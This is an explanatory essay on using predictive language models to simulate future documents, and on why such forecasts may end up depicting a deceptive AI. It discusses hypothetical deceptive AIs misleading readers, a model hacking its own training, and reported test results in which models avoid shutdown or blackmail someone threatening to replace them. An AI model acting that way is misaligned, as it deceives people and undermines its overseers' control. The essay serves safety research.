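# Self-fulfilling prophecies when a generative model simulates the future, and why a world without advanced AI is hard to ask for

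## What it means to ask a generative model about the future

A generative model, also called a predictive model, is an AI system trained to output what is likely to come next, given what came before. Developers first train large language models this way, adjusting them on enormous amounts of text until they assign high probability to the words that actually follow. Since 2022, a small group of AI safety researchers has been working out how people might use a much stronger model of this kind, one that could forecast documents nobody has written yet.

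Their usual example is the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A user gives the model the forum's address and a date some years ahead, such as one in 2050, and asks for the contents of the page. To answer well, the model has to infer a plausible course of events up to that date and write what researchers would most likely have posted by then. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see this as a way to get future insights early. Some problems may take many years of people building on one another's results, and safety researchers may not have those years before very powerful AI arrives. With a good enough forecast, they could read the results first. James Lucassen (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, puts the plan more bluntly: simulate a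 world that does the research, then "plagiarize this research and win".

Alignment research is the running example, but Hubinger and colleagues expect the same difficulties with any equally hard task. *The Case for Predictive Models* (Rubi Hudson, 2024) also proposes using such models to forecast the effects of policies that a company or government is considering.

But the 2050 forum probably exists in a world with advanced AI. An AI system, possibly one with reason to mislead readers, may have written some of the posts. Some of the researchers may also be consulting a model much like the one making the forecast.

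### What the model predicts

Hudson describes a predictive model as something that takes in a snapshot of the world and returns a probability distribution over later snapshots. Each snapshot shows only a small part of the world, such as the text on a page or the image from a security camera, and the model has to fill in the rest from what it already learned. Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for any process that turns the world into data. A language model's camera has many steps. People write about some events, part of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model learns to predict. A request can't access anything that could never leave a trace in this data.

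To predict the end of that chain well, a model needs some representation of the earlier links. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable language model would only imitate authors one at a time, because what a person writes depends so heavily on that person's surroundings. They also don't expect the model to contain a complete replica of the world. It more likely represents an author's immediate environment in some detail and distant events only roughly.

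The literature calls the result a simulated world, meaning the course of events that the model infers to explain what the user supplied and to continue the text. The argument requires only that the model's output depend on some estimate, however sketchy, of what has happened and who is writing, which is much less than a literal simulation. A commenter on one of the early posts raised a fair objection to the stronger idea that a model simulates whole worlds, calling it science fiction and pointing out that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, predicts how a protein folds without simulating the folding.

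### Conditioning

Conditioning a model means giving it observations and asking what is likely given that they occurred. *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* (Jermyn, 2022) formalizes this for a language model, which defines a probability π(x) for every sequence x of a fixed number of tokens. Conditioning replaces π(x) with π(x | c(x)), the distribution over sequences that satisfy a constraint c. A prompt is a very restricted kind of constraint that fixes certain tokens in advance, such as "the first four words are *Mary had a little*". Many useful constraints, such as "this text never involves violence", can't be expressed by fixing tokens.

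Fine-tuning, meaning further training toward a reward, can reach some of the constraints that prompts cannot. Let r(x) be the reward for a sequence, and let β set the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training converges, the new distribution is

π′(x) ∝ π(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

which has the form of a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The catch, as Jermyn points out, is that it may be unclear what the evidence is evidence of. A reward for text that people rate as positive could make stories of people helping each other more likely. On another reading of the same reward it could make them less likely, by implying a world with little social trust.

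In either case the constraint changes more than the surface of the text. Write *w* for a possible course of events and *o* for the observation the user supplies. An ideal predictor weighs each course of events by

P(w | o) ∝ P(o | w) · P(w)

that is, by how probable it was to begin with and how strongly it would lead one to expect the observation. The continuation then comes from the worlds that score well on the two together.

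This inference works backward in time as well as forward, because a later event can be evidence about an earlier one without causing it. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, if we learn that somebody will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. To use made-up numbers, suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that treasure lies under a particular garden. If it does, tomorrow's newspaper reports a find with probability one half. If it doesn't, the newspaper reports one anyway, because of a hoax, with probability 1 in 100,000. The probability of a true report is then 0.0005, and that of a hoax report is about 0.00001. Conditioning on the report leaves only these two possibilities, still in a ratio of about fifty to one, so the model puts about 98% on the treasure having been there all along.

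The explanation a model infers depends on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning on the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model with data showing that he grew up there would need another explanation, and might infer an earthquake, since earthquakes are hard to foresee even for a very good predictor. Its simulated future would then include a natural disaster that the user hadn't asked about.

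Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) describes an apparent advantage of this approach. Conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, regardless of how well they achieve any goal. A model asked for a world with a lot of paperclips would describe someone buying a lot of them at a store, whereas a system built to maximize paperclips might do something drastic. A strong model asked for the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes would account for how society had changed by then and how long before impact communications would fail. Filling in the most likely background in this way also causes the problems discussed later.

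### Observations are not facts

Users would like to condition on facts, such as that alignment has been solved and that a given text is the solution. They can only condition on observations, meaning things the model's camera could record. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional and illustrate it with a diamond in a vault, an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but it would show one whether the diamond was safe or a thief had taken it and placed a picture in front of the lens.

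The Toronto newspaper example works the same way. Suppose the prior chance of treasure under the garden falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 and nothing else changes. The honest route now has probability 0.0000005 and the hoax still has 0.00001, so given the same report, a hoax is about 95% likely. A request that would be safe when its honest explanation is common can therefore go wrong when that explanation is rare, even with the same wording.

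Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this by giving a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It replied that there was, unfortunately, no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit), the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution. Two prompts on one fine-tuned model are hardly a test, but the added words plausibly suggested a different kind of author. They produced only a claim to have solved the problem.

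Dates raise the same difficulty. Johannes Treutlein (2022) observes in *Training goals for large language models* that merely including "2030" in the prompt doesn't distinguish a text written in 2030 from one written today by someone pretending it is 2030. Treutlein suggests feeding in the date as an observation about the world, separate from the text the model is to continue. Lucassen sketches how a user might do this in practice. To ask for a world that coordinated on alignment, the user would write a stack of fake press statements, news articles and research papers that such a world would produce, finish with a title like "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and let the model write the paper.

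*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) contains the most ambitious request of this type. The observations in the prompt describe a humanity that bans research into machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of GDP on alignment for two thousand years. Researchers in the year 4000 produce a textbook with proofs, others spend a century checking it, and the prompt ends where the textbook's contents should begin. The prompt states these events as facts ("humanity coordinates"), but a real model would receive only records of them.

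Jermyn is aware of the gap. Another prompt in the same post introduces a simulated researcher, Alice, whose solutions to 47 open problems have satisfied three proof-checking programs and seven respected humans. Jermyn notes that if Alice had secretly taken over her world, she could have manipulated all ten. He proposes having the model print some of the proofs, then checking them in the real world. This seems right for work that a machine can check, but much of alignment research consists of arguments that no proof checker can certify.

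### What the argument takes for granted

Nobody in this literature claims that every language model behaves as an ideal predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list rival descriptions of what a trained model might be, from a loose bundle of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power, and ask what would follow if it were a predictor. Hudson leaves open whether existing language models truly predict text or only react to it, but expects real prediction to emerge if capabilities keep rising to dangerous levels.

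The first assumption is that the model really predicts. The second is that it is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output only for that output's accuracy. A model that also optimized for its later scores might write something now that makes the rest of the text easier to predict. Treutlein considers an extreme case in which the model outputs text that hacks its own training process, so that every future example becomes trivial to predict. A myopic model gains nothing directly from such a move. The third assumption is that the model has no aims of its own, so it has no preference about whether or how its answer changes the world.

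These assumptions are generous, but Hubinger and colleagues have reasons for starting with them. Accuracy is a simple goal that fits in a short equation, so training may be more likely to instill it than something as complicated as human values. They call this the easiest version they know of the problem of getting a model to adopt the goal its developers chose. The assumptions also set aside the familiar worry about a scheming model, so the argument can focus on what else could go wrong.

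A lot can go wrong even if the model has no aims, because it may be predicting something that does. Hubinger and colleagues say that a pure predictor would never take a step such as turning the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it is predicting an agent that would. The central worry is a deceptive AI inside the simulated world that has its own goals and shapes what people see in order to mislead them. An accurate forecast of that world would include the AI's deceptions.

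Lucassen lists two further assumptions that the others do not. The first is that the model never considers whether something outside the world, such as aliens, is simulating all of it. The second is that copies of the model inside the simulated world never produce output that a human reads. This second assumption makes manipulation much easier to analyze, but it is odd to expect it of the actual future, where the people who write on the forum would have the same reasons to consult such a model as its present users.

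### Where the idea came from

The idea of asking an AI about the future is older than the theory about it. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to put to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. One entry in the thread under Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) proposed having the oracle predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, and a reply asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate the readers. Wei Dai won $350 for suggestions of this kind, according to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020). The version for generative models took shape in the summer of 2022, with much of the work connected to Evan Hubinger. His question about detecting deception prompted Jermyn's first post, and he mentored Treutlein and Jose, who each published a post on July 18. Treutlein credits the main idea to Kyle McDonell and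 Laria Reynolds, and Jose credits the pseudonymous writer Janus. Jermyn posted a sequel on July 21, and Lucassen's strategy followed on September 1. In early 2023 Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Hudson and Kate Woolverton brought the work together in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which also ran as a series of posts that February.

By Hudson's account, the paper met with approval but little discussion, and by April 2024 most of its authors had moved on to other work. A critic commenting on Hudson's essay thought the plan would make developers wait for larger and riskier models when smaller ones, used in ordinary ways, could do the same job. Hudson answered that the larger models were coming anyway and would bring these problems. If he is right, the analysis matters even to people who would never ask a model to simulate the forum of 2050.

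Jermyn's sequel addresses the problem that people in the simulated future will probably want to query the model too. A forecast that has to account for its own influence may become a self-fulfilling prophecy, helping to bring about what it predicts. Asking for a world in which nobody uses such models creates another problem, because that world is so unlikely that a deceptive AI becomes one of the better explanations for it. Jermyn suggests two alternatives. One is to "push the end of the training set back", so that the model does not appear in its own data and nobody would plausibly build it during the simulated years. The other is to condition on "a very early disaster that prevents the model from being used", such as a worldwide shortage of the chips that AI runs on. Jermyn was not fully satisfied with either, and acknowledged that the disaster might still, on balance, make a deceptive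 AI more likely.

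## What a language model learns from its data about the future and about AI

The plan to read the 2050 Alignment Forum early fails if the model only imitates someone pretending that it is 2050. Its training data contains no real documents from 2050, but it contains many by people pretending to write from the future. Novelists do this, and users of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, have played a game of writing Wikipedia articles from the future.

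### Where the camera stops

How the model uses the date depends on what it has learned about its "camera", the process that turns the world into training data. A security camera delivers its frames in order, so a model that predicts the next frame always predicts something later than what it has seen. A language model's documents come from many different years in no strict order, so the time of collection is, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, a hidden variable that the model has to estimate.

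The model's predictions also depend on what it has learned about when data collection ends. If developers will keep gathering text from the internet, a page dated 2035 could be a real page from that year, and the right response to the date is a forecast. If collection ended for good on some day before 2035, any collected page with that date must be fiction, a hoax or a typing error. Both assumptions fit every document in the training data equally well, so the data alone can't settle which one a model learns. Hubinger and colleagues think a model should not give open-ended collection too low a probability, because the data already spans many years and developers may well train a model on text up to 2021, say, and then fine-tune it on text from 2022.

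The same request for a page dated 2035 can lead a model to predict a real page or a falsely dated one, depending on how likely it thinks it is that data collection continued until then. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in a million in today's data carries a false date of 2035, and that if collection continued that long, 5% of all documents would carry a true one. A model that gives continued collection a probability of 1 in 10,000 should weigh a real 2035 page at 0.000005 and a falsely dated one at 0.000001, so the page is about 83% likely to be real. If the model instead gives continued collection a probability of one in a billion, the chance that the page is real drops to about 1 in 20,000.

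Users can try to rule out pretence by adding more observations to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", a title that would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious book. A user could add that the post was still up on several other days, that news outlets covered it, and that named researchers had cryptographically signed it. But many unlikely observations together can make the text look like a prompt written for a language model. The training data contains such prompts, so the most likely continuation may become more of the prompt.

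### How models treat dates after their cutoff

In early 2023 the evidence on how language models treat text about the future was anecdotal. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also missed obvious errors, such as a story about Democrats' success in the midterms in a year without midterms and one about snow in New York in July. When it wrote texts set in the future, it tended to use "today" for the actual present. The researchers believed only weakly that the model took text about the future for fiction, and because of these tests they removed an example from their own paper in which a future date had seemed to improve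 the output.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier methods in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the verb that came next. The year at which the verb changes from "was" to "is" or "will" is the year the model treats as the present in its grammar. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average.

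They then stated a different current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), trying each year from 1900 to 2250. A model with one billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to read such a statement, gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked directly, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. With 2058 in the system prompt, for instance, it answered 2058, but its verb tenses placed the present in 2030. Larger models did somewhat better. The best result was 53%, from a model with 27 billion parameters, though another of that size reached only 26%. Choosing a verb tense is very different from forecasting, and a model could in principle reason well about 2058 while getting its verbs wrong. Still, the models seem to repeat the stated year when asked without otherwise treating it as the present.

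Something similar happened in ordinary use with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post from that month, describes asking it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". A second post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, quotes reasoning from February 2026 about whether the year was "a prompt for predictions or a fictional setting". The model nearly always reached a sensible answer eventually. These are two users' reports about one model. But the documents were real, and the model questioned whether they were because they were later than its training data, as one would expect if it had learned to model a data collection process that stopped on a fixed date.

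A date can also change a model's output without giving it any information about the time. Many open models come with a template that inserts the day's date into the hidden text before each request. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied only that date in six models. When they replaced one random date from 2024 to 2026 with another, a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong, while overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once. Most of these switches are probably noise. Dates in 1970 and 2000 had no more effect than random recent ones. They also searched all years up to 9999 for the most disruptive dates, and found one in the year 3846 that lowered the accuracy of one of Meta's Llama models by 36.5 points.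 The large losses in the Llama models came mostly from refusals to answer. A user who puts a far-future date on a request might therefore get a forecast, a piece of fiction or a refusal.

Models are also bad at identifying when their training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff that a developer reports, the cutoff that the model gives, and an estimate from testing the model's knowledge. For xAI's Grok 3, these were November 2024, October 2023 and December 2024. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years afterward, so the last months before a cutoff are underrepresented in the data. Developers' dates are also unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated cutoff, and that data on users' preferences, which developers collect later, can add slightly more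 recent information. This uncertainty might help with forecasts by making a model less likely to dismiss a date just past the end of its data, but it would hardly help with a date as far off as 2035.

Models do forecast when asked directly about a future event, and a growing body of research tests how well. *FOReCAst* (2025) found no clear tendency for models to do better on events soon after their cutoff than on later ones. It also notes that pretraining generally doesn't reward predictions about future developments. To improve forecasting, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) turns daily news articles into questions and trains models to answer them. A question about whether something will happen makes it clear that the user wants a forecast, but a request for the text of a web page leaves that unclear.

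Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would ask a model for a document dated 2035 and check whether it reflects how the world would probably have changed by then. The closest work may be one step in *Time-R1* (2025), which trained a forecasting model on synthetic news for August 2024 to February 2025 and kept the real news from those months for the final test. DeepSeek-V3, whose data ended in July 2024, wrote the synthetic articles from prompts that each contained three real headlines and summaries from the preceding months. The articles were usable as training material, but plausible imitations of news could have served that purpose as well as accurate predictions.

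If models do write as though from the present, some of the dangers of simulating a future full of AI systems are reduced. But the models will also produce only what could plausibly exist now, which limits what users can get from them. Hubinger and colleagues were undecided about whether it would be safer or more useful for a model to predict the future or variations on the present.

### Training a model to forecast

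Hubinger and colleagues suggest two changes to training that could make a model interpret a future date as the user intends. One is to train in order of time, so that at every point the model has seen only the past and must predict what comes next. A request about next month would then look just like the tasks it was trained on. Long steps would be harder to learn, because thirty years of data contain nearly 11,000 examples of predicting one day ahead but only three separate decades. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that robustly predicts a minute ahead could probably be applied repeatedly to reach much further, but they are less confident that it would generalize to long spans in a single step.

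Finance researchers have built models whose training data stops at a set date, because testing whether a model could have forecast the 2008 crash is worthless if it has already read about it. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) starts with models whose data ends in 1999 and continues their training on later text, step by step. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) added a chat interface to models of this kind. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate components on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For each question, they switch off every component whose slice ends after the question's date, which cut errors from later knowledge by up to 15%.

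The largest of these efforts, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of date-filtered web text. The models come close to ordinary models of similar size in language comprehension, and portfolios based on their forecasts earned strong returns in tests on later data. So a model can learn something about the future from text that stops at a given date. But these projects aimed to keep later knowledge out of the model, and predicting returns is a much narrower task than writing a forum post as if from a changed world.

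The other suggestion is for developers to add metadata to every training document, giving its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a document labelled "alignmentforum.org, 2035". In a version that Hubinger and colleagues credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, the labels appear at random points within the text, so a user could start a label at any point to see what date and address the model predicts for the text.

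A label is still only an observation, so a model trained on some wrong labels would have reason to doubt a surprising one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to honest labels in all training data. Users could still put false dates in their prompts, as long as the model predicts text from the training data rather than text that people type into it later.

According to *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Dhingra and colleagues built timestamps into pretraining in 2022. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested metadata labels on artificial languages with simple grammars. Models trained with the labels became worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but with longer prompts they caught up and did better on later tasks.

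The results on verb tense suggest that developers would have to add the labels early. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their small model with a sentence stating the current year and another without it. The share of correctly stated years rose from 50.7% to 94.6%, but the year implied by the model's verb tense hardly changed in either copy. They also fine-tuned on text with every year shifted by a fixed amount. The year implied by tense came within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, but it stayed at 2020 for three earlier targets and was 2022 for a target of 2223. Apparently, it is hard to change the sense of the present a model learns in pretraining by adding a much smaller amount of text at the end.

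### AI-written text in the training data

A model that did write a real forecast would also have to infer who wrote the page. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it produced a bland essay about jobs and misuse that ended by correctly naming "an AI writer" as its author. When they asked for the author right after the title, before any essay, the model gave the name Sophia. The guess may have changed because the essay read like an AI's work, or because a line about authorship at the end of an article is itself typical of AI-written pages. Developers had also fine-tuned the model to act as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The essay was only one sample from an old model.

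Language models now have far more AI-written text to learn from. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, and corrected for the detectors' known error rates. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

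The share of AI-generated text is higher among new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimate it at roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also reports 35% for English pages dated after ChatGPT's release in a July 2026 crawl, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date.

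Developers don't train on a random sample of the web, so their training data may contain a different proportion of AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A developer who prefers well-known sources will collect less AI text.

Even so, a good predictor should now start with a substantial probability that any given page is AI-written, and the details of a request can raise it. If the probability starts at 24% and the page has a feature twice as common in AI text as in human text, it rises to about 39%. The page's date has a larger effect. At the current pace, half of all pages would contain AI text by the end of 2029, so a model that extended the trend would predict that an AI helped write most pages from 2035, whatever the user asked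 for. Nearly all of today's AI text is presumably harmless, and an AI author need not be deceptive, but the user wanted to know what human researchers would write. Developers could try to remove AI text from the training data, a remedy similar to moving the cutoff back.

### How text about AI affects a model's conduct

Training data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including decades of fiction about machines that turn on people and many technical papers about how they might. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave and then behave that way, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Here the text shapes the model's behavior through training, whereas a forecast can change the events it describes when people read it and act on it.

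Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

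The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good option and a bad option. The bad option would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by avoiding a shutdown. Most of the scenarios came from articles and blog posts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The rest came from textbooks and described situations that no synthetic document covered. The figures show how often each model chose the bad option before any further training.

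| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that extended to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that bad documents do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. On the textbook scenarios, the bad documents made no difference. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary web text about AI has some bad influence.

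Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further to be helpful assistants, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on the bad documents also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to train away. Training on the good documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four points. Because of the expense, the team trained each version only once, and none went through the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that is now standard at the leading companies.

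OpenAI added that step in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which reported on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models from 2025. The researchers made three copies after pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training.

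On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On other tests, that order mostly disappeared. In five of seven tests based on conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same. The copy trained on good documents was less likely to blackmail somebody who threatened to replace it, but the copy trained on bad documents did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, for example by writing code for an impossible task, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the choice of documents did.

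OpenAI calls these results preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may work better during pretraining. Both sets of documents also raised scores on the conversation tests above those of the copy trained on neither, so training on stories about the problem seems to have helped regardless of how they ended.

These experiments also bear on forecasts. Tice and colleagues designed their questions to measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model asked to simulate the forum of 2050 has to make a similar prediction about the AIs of that time, and may well draw on the same text to do it. Nobody has tested whether adding good documents makes the AIs in a model's forecasts more honest. It might not be desirable, since a model trained on a slanted sample of the evidence could be wrong about real AI systems.

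### Whether trained agents are still predictors

The models that most people use in 2026 have gone through extensive reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. It is debatable whether a theory about predictors still applies to them. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) is an early statement of the view that it doesn't. Bereska and Gavves hold that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it, including people and other agents with any goals, without adopting those goals. They think reinforcement learning then turns the simulator into an agent with its own goals. At about the same time, Hubinger and colleagues thought that many fine-tuned models might still be predictors conditioned on something unusual, but they were unsure.

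Jermyn's formula for fine-tuning multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, fine-tuning multiplies the ratio of a successful answer's probability to a failed one's by about 2.7 when β is 1, by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and by a 44-digit number when β is 0.01. At that point the original model has almost no influence on whether the answer succeeds. However, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers that earn the same reward does not change. The formula gives no guarantee if the developer drops the penalty.

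The strongest argument that these models are still predictors is that much of what they learned in pretraining survives in behavior the rewards didn't target. Instruction-tuned models keep the tense of their training data even after they accept a new date. Gemini 3 Pro, a heavily trained reasoning model, still mistook real news for fiction. The documents in OpenAI's experiment still slightly affected the multiple-choice answers after reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models resisted further training and drifted back toward their pretrained behavior. On this view, a coding agent is a model predicting what a very capable AI assistant would do next, and the rewards have shaped which assistant it predicts.

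Some evidence about how agents behave counts against the predictor view. If an agent were predicting how an AI behaves, 230,000 stories about treacherous AIs should have made it more treacherous, but in OpenAI's more realistic tests they did not do so consistently. The rewards also don't depend on matching a text. A program is rewarded for passing its tests, however unlikely anyone was to write it, and long training of this kind can produce strategies that no author in the data used. People who hold the predictor view can answer that the rewards were stronger evidence than the stories about which AI to predict. That may be true, but they could have explained any other result the same way, so the view does little to help predict what an agent will do.

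The evidence is thin on both sides, and the answer may differ across parts of a model's behavior. The predictor view now looks weak for what an agent does in pursuit of a rewarded goal. It looks better for the background that a model fills in without any reward, such as what year it is or who probably wrote a page. Somebody who wants a forecast of the 2050 forum could also use the pretrained model instead of the finished agent, if its developer kept a copy from before the reinforcement learning.

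## How a distant or improbable request leads to a deceptive AI

According to Jermyn, a request for a forecast can lead the model to predict a deceptive AI if the user asks about a time so distant that one has probably arisen by then. The same can happen if the user asks for something so improbable that a deceptive AI becomes one of the better explanations for it. Avoiding both problems is hard, because a user who keeps the period short but still wants a great deal of research from it is asking for something improbable.

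### Distance

Let h be the probability that a deceptive AI arises in a given year if none has arisen before. The world gets through one year without such an AI with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The risk that one has arisen by the end of the simulated period is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

With an illustrative h of 2%, the risk is about 10% over 5 years, 38% over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, and 64% over 50 years. Keeping the risk below 10% over the two thousand years in Jermyn's textbook prompt would require h to stay under about 1 in 19,000, which is why that prompt includes a ban on AI research.

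A constant h is a simplification. The yearly risk probably rises as AI becomes more capable, and the model's estimate of it may also be uncertain. Suppose the model gives equal probability to an h of 0.1% and an h of 3.9%. The average is still 2%, but the risk over 50 years is 5% in one case and 86% in the other, or about 46% overall.

Splitting the work into many short forecasts may not avoid the risk. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each forecast has an independent probability p of containing a deceptive AI, a user can run only about 1/p of them before expecting to encounter one. At 2% a year, ten independent five-year forecasts carry the same 64% risk as a single fifty-year forecast. But the risks may be correlated. If the model has good evidence about whether a deceptive AI is coming, and only its users are in doubt, then nearly all the forecasts are dangerous or nearly none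 are, and running more adds little risk. Lucassen, in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, adds that a deceptive AI could weaken this correlation by keeping its traces off the internet, leaving the model less certain.

### Improbability

Suppose the user wants a full solution to alignment and asks for one that appears a year from now, to avoid simulating a more distant future. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one that quickly, so the model has to weigh that possibility against others, including one in which a deceptive AI published a false solution to manipulate its readers.

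Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. Similarly, as AI improves, an impressive piece of research is more likely to have an AI author. This can happen even if the training data contains no malign AI. A good predictor assigns some probability to such an AI existing, now or later, and a request for something people rarely produce raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligent AIs before any exist.

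To see how large the effect is, let q be the model's prior probability that a deceptive AI already exists and controls the relevant observations. Let c be the probability that the condition would come about if no such AI existed. Assume for now that the AI can produce any observation the user might ask for, and always does. The condition can then come about with a deceptive AI, which has probability q, or without one, which has probability (1 − q)c. Given that the condition holds, the probability of a deceptive AI is

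q / (q + (1 − q)c)

If q is 0.001, then out of a million possible worlds, a thousand contain a deceptive AI, and all of those match the condition. Of the other 999,000, only a fraction c match.

| c | Matching worlds with a deceptive AI | Matching worlds without one | Probability of a deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
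| 0.0001 | 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

Lucassen reaches the same result from the other direction. He writes n for the probability that a simulated world is "natural", meaning free of a manipulative AI, before the user adds any condition. If the condition has probability x in a natural world, the probability that the world is still natural once the condition holds is

nx / (nx + 1 − n)

Since n is 1 − q and x is c, this equals one minus the earlier expression. For c = 0.01, it gives a 91% chance of a natural world, the complement of the 9% in the table.

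### How improbable a request can safely be

Careful wording can't reduce the risk below q, which is the risk even for a condition that was certain to come about anyway. Once c falls below about q, a deceptive AI is the more likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues think q could be quite high by the time anyone has built such a strong predictor, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing. If q were 5%, the risk would be 34% for a condition with a 10% chance of coming about naturally, and 84% for one with a 1% chance.

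Both q and c are the model's probabilities, and its users may disagree with them. Lucassen assumes that no manipulative AI controls our world, on the grounds that we have already lost if one does, but the model's probabilities are not based on that assumption. The model may also have learned enough about a subject such as politics to give an event a far lower probability than its users would, and they would then take a much larger risk than they intended. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities beforehand. They expect this to work for future events but to be considerably harder for imagined changes to the present.

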